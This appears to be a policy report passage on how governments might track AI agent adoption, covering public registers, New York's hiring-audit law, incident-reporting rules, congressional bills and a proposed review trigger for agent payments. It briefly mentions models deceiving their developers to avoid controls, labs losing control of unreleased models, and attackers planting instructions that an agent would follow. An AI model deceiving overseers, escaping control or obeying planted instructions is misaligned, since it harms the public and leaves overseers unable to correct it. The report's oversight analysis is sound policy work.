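| Effects on people who don't use the agent | Occasional incidents | Some complaints | Hardly ever | Some complaints |

Where asking is the only way to find out, a regulator with legal powers can still learn a good deal, as the study of trading races in London showed. But that regulator knew which exchange to ask and what to ask for. A health regulator that doesn't know which hospitals use agents can't easily do the same.

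Private tools are probably the largest gap in the data. Stein's count is a minimum, because companies build many tools for their own use and never publish them. These tools may also be more consequential than the public ones. For instance, public medical tools can process images but not authorise prescriptions, and a hospital that wanted an agent to authorise them would probably build its own tool privately. Developers' reports may not fill the gap. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic leaves out any type of activity that only a few customers carry out, so an unusual and risky use at a single bank would not appear in its published results.

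Telemetry misses agents built on downloadable models, because anyone can run such a model on their own computers without its developer receiving usage data. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, three used downloadable models and 17 used closed ones, but this sample is too small to estimate a share for the whole economy. Some teams chose downloadable models because they had so much work for the agent that paying for each request would have cost too much, and others because they had to follow rules against sharing sensitive data. Telemetry may therefore miss some of the busiest agents and some of those that handle the most private information.

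The least visible group is the people whom agents affect but who never use one. One interviewed team had built an agent that helps clinicians request and obtain insurance approval. A survey or dashboard can count the clinicians as users, but its figures leave out the patients waiting for treatment. About half of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey mainly served an organisation's own employees, but that figure doesn't show whose cases the agents were working on. An insurer's agent with ten users could handle claims from ten thousand people and still look like a small internal project.

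## Ways to bring agent adoption to public and policy attention

Published figures seldom start a debate by themselves. Most journalists ignored a public database of drone strikes until leaks gave them a use for it, and Ukraine's monthly count of robot missions hasn't led to any known hearings on supply robots. For AI agents to get attention earlier, someone has to collect figures on their use, and someone with power needs a reason to respond by a set date.

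Five measures could help: notice or approval before use, public registers, mandatory incident reports, independent trackers, and reviews that start automatically when a count passes a preset number. Governments have already tried most of them on other kinds of software and machines.

### Notice or approval before use

A law can require an organisation to tell people about a system, or win a vote on it, before switching it on. AB 481 brought San Francisco's police robots to public attention before they had hurt anyone. The main objection is that there are too many agents to vote on individually. A board of supervisors can debate 17 robots, but an office can set up an agent in an afternoon, and a vote on each one would delay thousands of harmless ones. It would be more practical to vote on what agents are allowed to do. A city council could vote once on whether any agent may reject a benefit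 claim, for instance, and ignore agents that sort the post.

Requiring notice is less burdensome than requiring a vote, and New York City has tried it with hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must tell candidates about the tool, have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race, and post a summary of the results.

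The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires employers to publish the ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The researchers couldn't conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached another way. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and the law may cover only one of two companies that use identical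 software.

An employer with no posted audit may therefore not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have withheld a bad audit result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Withheld results may also explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit that showed bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit in which 75% of test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department in charge. That department had reviewed 32 companies' posted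 audits and found one problem, while state auditors who reviewed the same audits found at least 17 possible problems.

By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports published under the law, covering 116 audits. But the reports can't show how many employers use such software, and a similar law for agents would most need to reveal how widely agents are used.

### Public registers

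A public register lists which systems are in use, who uses them, and for what. A reporter who hears complaints about a benefits office can look up whether it uses an algorithm, and a legislator can ask why a system isn't on the list. The main objection is that organisations write their own entries and largely decide which systems to include.

Britain's register of algorithmic tools grew slowly until the government made reporting compulsory. The government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing these tools, in November 2021. The register had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), so more than two years of mostly voluntary reporting had produced about six. *Designing transparency for government AI*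 put the total at 125 by spring 2026.

Departments had by then published records for the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025. The target did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments, and most of the growth in agents came after the cut-off date. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* is therefore too generous in describing the records as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service also evaluated whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but its progress page gives no results.

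The Dutch register is much larger. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,450 in June 2026, a rate that would double the total in about 23 months. This rate measures how fast officials write descriptions, and the use of algorithms may be growing faster or slower. Utrecht had published 45 descriptions, and Eindhoven, the country's fifth-largest city, had published 6. Maastricht had joined the register but published none. Utrecht may use more algorithms than the others, or its officials may be more diligent about describing them.

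Only 41 of the Dutch entries are labelled as high-risk AI. The true number is probably higher. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as mere algorithms. Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that organisations may also withhold information that would undermine criminal investigations, but must then keep internal records.

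The US federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 105% growth in a year, from 1,757 uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%, which fits the 2024 total of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to list research projects it previously left out and that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, growth from the higher 2024 total was about 51%.

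Agents could easily go unnoticed in this inventory. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively, including writing code, managing cybersecurity controls, handling help-desk tickets and booking travel, all of which agents can do. An agency that replaced a chatbot with an agent that writes and runs its own code might still report only that it uses AI to generate code. Individual entries have no field for how many cases a system handles, so an agent that reads ten letters a week counts the same as one that reads a million. The inventory also excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

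Agencies must report more about "high-impact" uses, such as whether anyone tested the system before deployment. But a use counts as high-impact only if AI is a "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies have used that wording to decide that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact are not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision process at all. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

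New York's hiring law has the same weakness, because it too lets an organisation avoid scrutiny by saying that a person makes the decision. Almost any agent could qualify for that exemption if an employee clicks "approve" at the end, and Bode and Watts found that such approval can mean little in air defence. A register of agents would work better if it listed every agent that takes part in a decision and separately recorded what the human reviewer does.

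The European Union's AI Act will create a public database of high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants, score credit and decide on public benefits. Companies that supply these systems must register them, and so must public authorities that use them, but private users generally don't have to. The database should therefore show that a hiring agent is on sale, but not which private employers use it.

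The database is also late. The EU amended the Act in June 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the main rules on high-risk systems. Registration depends on which systems count as high-risk, so the database is unlikely to yield much before then. The negotiators did restore a useful requirement that suppliers register a system even if they consider it exempt from the high-risk rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. New York has no such requirement. A list of claimed exemptions at least lets researchers see who claims one and dispute it.

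### Mandatory incident reports

Incident-reporting rules require companies to tell a regulator when something goes wrong. They have worked fairly well for robotaxis, whose crash reports anyone can download. The main objection is that they take effect only after someone has been harmed, and that they miss harms that fall below the reporting threshold or that nobody connects to the system.

Legislators have set a very high threshold for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If an agent paid $50,000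 of a small firm's money to a fraudster, nobody would have to report it under SB 53. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, who may never learn what a customer's agent did.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would define incidents differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft doesn't require actual harm, so it would include near misses, but that, unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developers to avoid their controls.

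The EU's incident rules cover less severe incidents, including serious harm to a person's health or property, but for most products they too apply only to high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. The amended Act also puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many of the best-known agents come from companies that also make the underlying model, so one office could have fairly good information about them.

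Campaigners can use incidents to draw policymakers' attention. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If the groups are right, the public can't know what share of the incidents it has heard about.

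### Three bills in Congress and the cost of waiting

Washington's interest in AI rules rose sharply after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate, most visible among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months. News about what a model could do changed their position, and the bills that followed are also mostly about models.

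*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it together in July, but Obernolte is not formally on Trahan's revised version.
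- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of the bills in that comparison would establish which banks, hospitals or government offices use agents. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent sent someone's savings to the wrong account, that person could sue the developer, and the lawsuit might reveal details that no register contains.

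Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the use of some kind of agent doubled every 4.5 months, it would grow over that time by a factor of

2^(18/4.5) = 2⁴ = 16

If the number of agents doubled every four and a half months, a regulator who studied 10,000 of them while drafting rules would face 160,000 when the rules took effect 18 months later. Growth could be slower. Ukraine's robot missions doubled at about that rate for nine months and then nearly stopped growing, and with a doubling time of two years, the number of agents would grow by only about 68% in 18 months. Waiting also has benefits, since companies need time to prepare and regulators need time to hire staff. But the regulator could count agents from the start of the wait, because counting them restricts nobody.

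### Independent trackers and agent identifiers

Independent trackers need neither a law nor the operator's consent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's strike data had this advantage over official figures, and Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents has it too. The main objection is that outsiders can count only what leaves a public trace. Trackers also depend on grants and a few committed people, so they can become outdated or close.

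Agents would be much easier to track if their emails, web requests and payments carried a label marking them as an agent's work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes such labels, called agent identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier can also include which agent acted and who is responsible for that agent. A website could then count its agent visitors, and a person who received a strange email could find out whom to complain to.

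Few agents label themselves today, as the index of 30 agents showed. A company gains little by labelling its agents if websites block them while admitting unlabelled rivals. Fraudsters won't label theirs. Labels would probably spread faster where whoever the agent deals with can require them, as a bank can with its own customers.

### Reviews that start at a preset number

The fifth device most directly addresses the lack of response to published figures. Legislators set a threshold in advance, and when the count passes it, officials must hold a review by a fixed date, even if there has been no scandal and nobody has persuaded a busy committee to act.

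There is little direct experience with such reviews, but related rules exist. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms above a certain number of users, and stock exchanges' circuit breakers halt trading after a preset price move. Both rules use fairly well-defined quantities, whereas counts of AI are often poorly defined. If the federal inventory had triggered reviews, NASA would have set one off by changing what it reported. A company near the limit could also split one agent into several or relabel it as ordinary software. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, although an unnecessary review would take only some hearings and staff time.

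### A design for agents that make payments

Payments are a good place to try such a review, because banks already record every transaction, and each one is a clear unit to count. Britain's trial with its financial authorities counted the public tools that let agents make payments. The hypothetical design below would count the payments themselves.

| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| What firms count | Payments that an AI agent set up, with their total value, and how many of them a person approved first |
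| Who reports | Banks, card companies, other payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges, once a month |
| What the regulator publishes | National totals by type of payment, without naming firms or customers |
| What triggers a review | 625,000 agent payments in a month, or the same share of all payments by value |
| What happens next | A public hearing within two months, and within four a written decision to propose rules or an explanation of why none are needed |

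A payment set up by an agent counts even if a person approved it, so firms can't avoid the count by adding an approval button that an employee clicks without looking. The separate figure for approvals shows whether people are gradually becoming less involved. Firms would need to label each payment that an agent sets up, much as European trading firms already flag orders that come from an algorithm.

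The trigger of 625,000 comes from working backwards. Suppose people in this country make a billion payments a month, and legislators want rules in force before agents make 1% of them, or 10 million. Suppose also that agent payments double every 4.5 months and that making rules takes 18 months from the trigger. The count that should start the review is then

trigger = C / 2^(L/T) = 10,000,000 / 2^(18/4.5) = 625,000

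where C is the level by which the rules should be ready, L is the time needed to make them and T is the doubling time. If agents made 100,000 payments in January, they would reach the trigger about a year later, and by the deadline for the decision they would be making about 1.2 million a month.

The payment volume that should trigger the review depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time is a year, the review could wait until agents make about 3.5 million payments a month. If it is 2.6 months, as it recently was for the number of public tools for executing payments, the review should start at about 82,000 payments a month and, in this example, would already be overdue in January. The regulator should recalculate the trigger every few months from the measured growth.

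The count would miss some payments. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser can look like a human shopper, and one that holds its own cryptocurrency wallet may not pay through any firm that reports. The regulator could estimate how many browser payments are missed by making test purchases with popular agents. If 60% of the test payments were labelled, dividing the official count by 0.6 would give a rough total. The regulator could use the British method of counting public tools to choose which agents to test.

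Monthly totals would also be useless against a sudden run on a bank by many agents at once. Supervisors would need figures at least daily for that, and they would have good reason not to publish them.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Identifiers raise serious privacy concerns. If an agent carried the same label everywhere, websites could combine their records and track its owner across, for example, a pharmacy's site and a political party's. The label could instead name only the product and its maker, while the bank, which already knows the owner's identity, keeps that record. Published totals carry less risk, but a figure for a small town or a rare type of payment could still expose somebody, so the regulator would have to merge small categories.

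Cost is a stronger objection to detailed records than to simple counts. American exchanges and brokers have fought for years over the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every order. Under the payments design, each firm would report only a few numbers a month. The main expense would be setting up the labels, and a small payment firm might reasonably ask for an exemption until its agent traffic reached some minimum.

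Companies have a good case for keeping secret how an agent works, but a much weaker case for hiding whether they use it on the public. The flags that Europe requires on algorithmic trading orders, for instance, don't reveal anyone's code. A payment firm may fear that rivals will learn how much business its agents bring in. Publishing only the firms' combined figures mostly solves this, unless one firm has nearly the whole market.

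Security can also sometimes justify withholding details. A public entry that names the exact agent a hospital uses could help an attacker who knows how to plant instructions that the agent would follow. The hospital could publish what the agent does and who is responsible for it, and give the technical details only to its regulator.

### The case against seeking attention

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues that people who want good AI policy should often try to keep it out of the public eye. Leicht expects AI to become a prominent political issue anyway. Politicians will then attach it to their existing fights over corporate power, jobs or children's safety, and voters will blame it for unemployment from any source. Its benefits, such as slightly faster growth or better drugs, will be harder to notice than layoffs. In Leicht's view, the fate of a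 bill will depend more on the economy and the public mood than on whether the bill would work.

Leicht sees some uses for public pressure. Large-scale redistribution to people who lose work could never pass without it, and it is good at stopping proposals, as when a very mixed coalition defeated attempts to block state AI laws. But Leicht thinks international treaties and rules on the most advanced models need a precision that is lost in a public fight, and a second-best version of such a rule may be worse than none. In those areas, Leicht wants industry and its critics to compromise early and quietly. Where public attention is inevitable, advocates should circulate workable proposals before politicians turn to bad ones.

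Leicht admits that delaying the public's say raises a democratic problem, but argues in *Seductive Salience* that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, after which voters can judge the result.

Two of the earlier cases support the worry about volatility. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their vote on police robots within a week, and the collapse of FTX split opinion on regulation along party lines.

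But Culpepper found that managers of large firms kept getting their way on takeover law, which is good reason to doubt that quiet negotiation produces neutral, careful policy. Leicht replies that AI is different because the advocates of regulation are well funded and already have access to policymakers. That may be true of rules for the most advanced models, which several organisations work on full time. It is much less true for an insurance claimant whose case is handled by an agent, since the claimant has no lobbyist and may not know the agent exists. Leicht's answer to the democratic objection has a similar gap, because voters can't judge a record on something they have never heard of.

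Leicht's advice to prepare proposals before attention arrives fits Culpepper's point about policy entrepreneurs such as Alastair Mactaggart. The two differ over what happens if attention never comes. Leicht thinks experts may then reach a sensible compromise, while Culpepper's evidence suggests that the best-organised side usually wins.

The five devices are also meant to attract narrower attention than the kind Leicht warns about. A hearing on agent payments would probably draw bankers, consumer groups and a few reporters, and would be unlikely to make AI an election issue. The figures might even reduce the volatility. If voters blame AI for every rise in unemployment, politicians and journalists could check that claim against a reliable count of where agents do the work.
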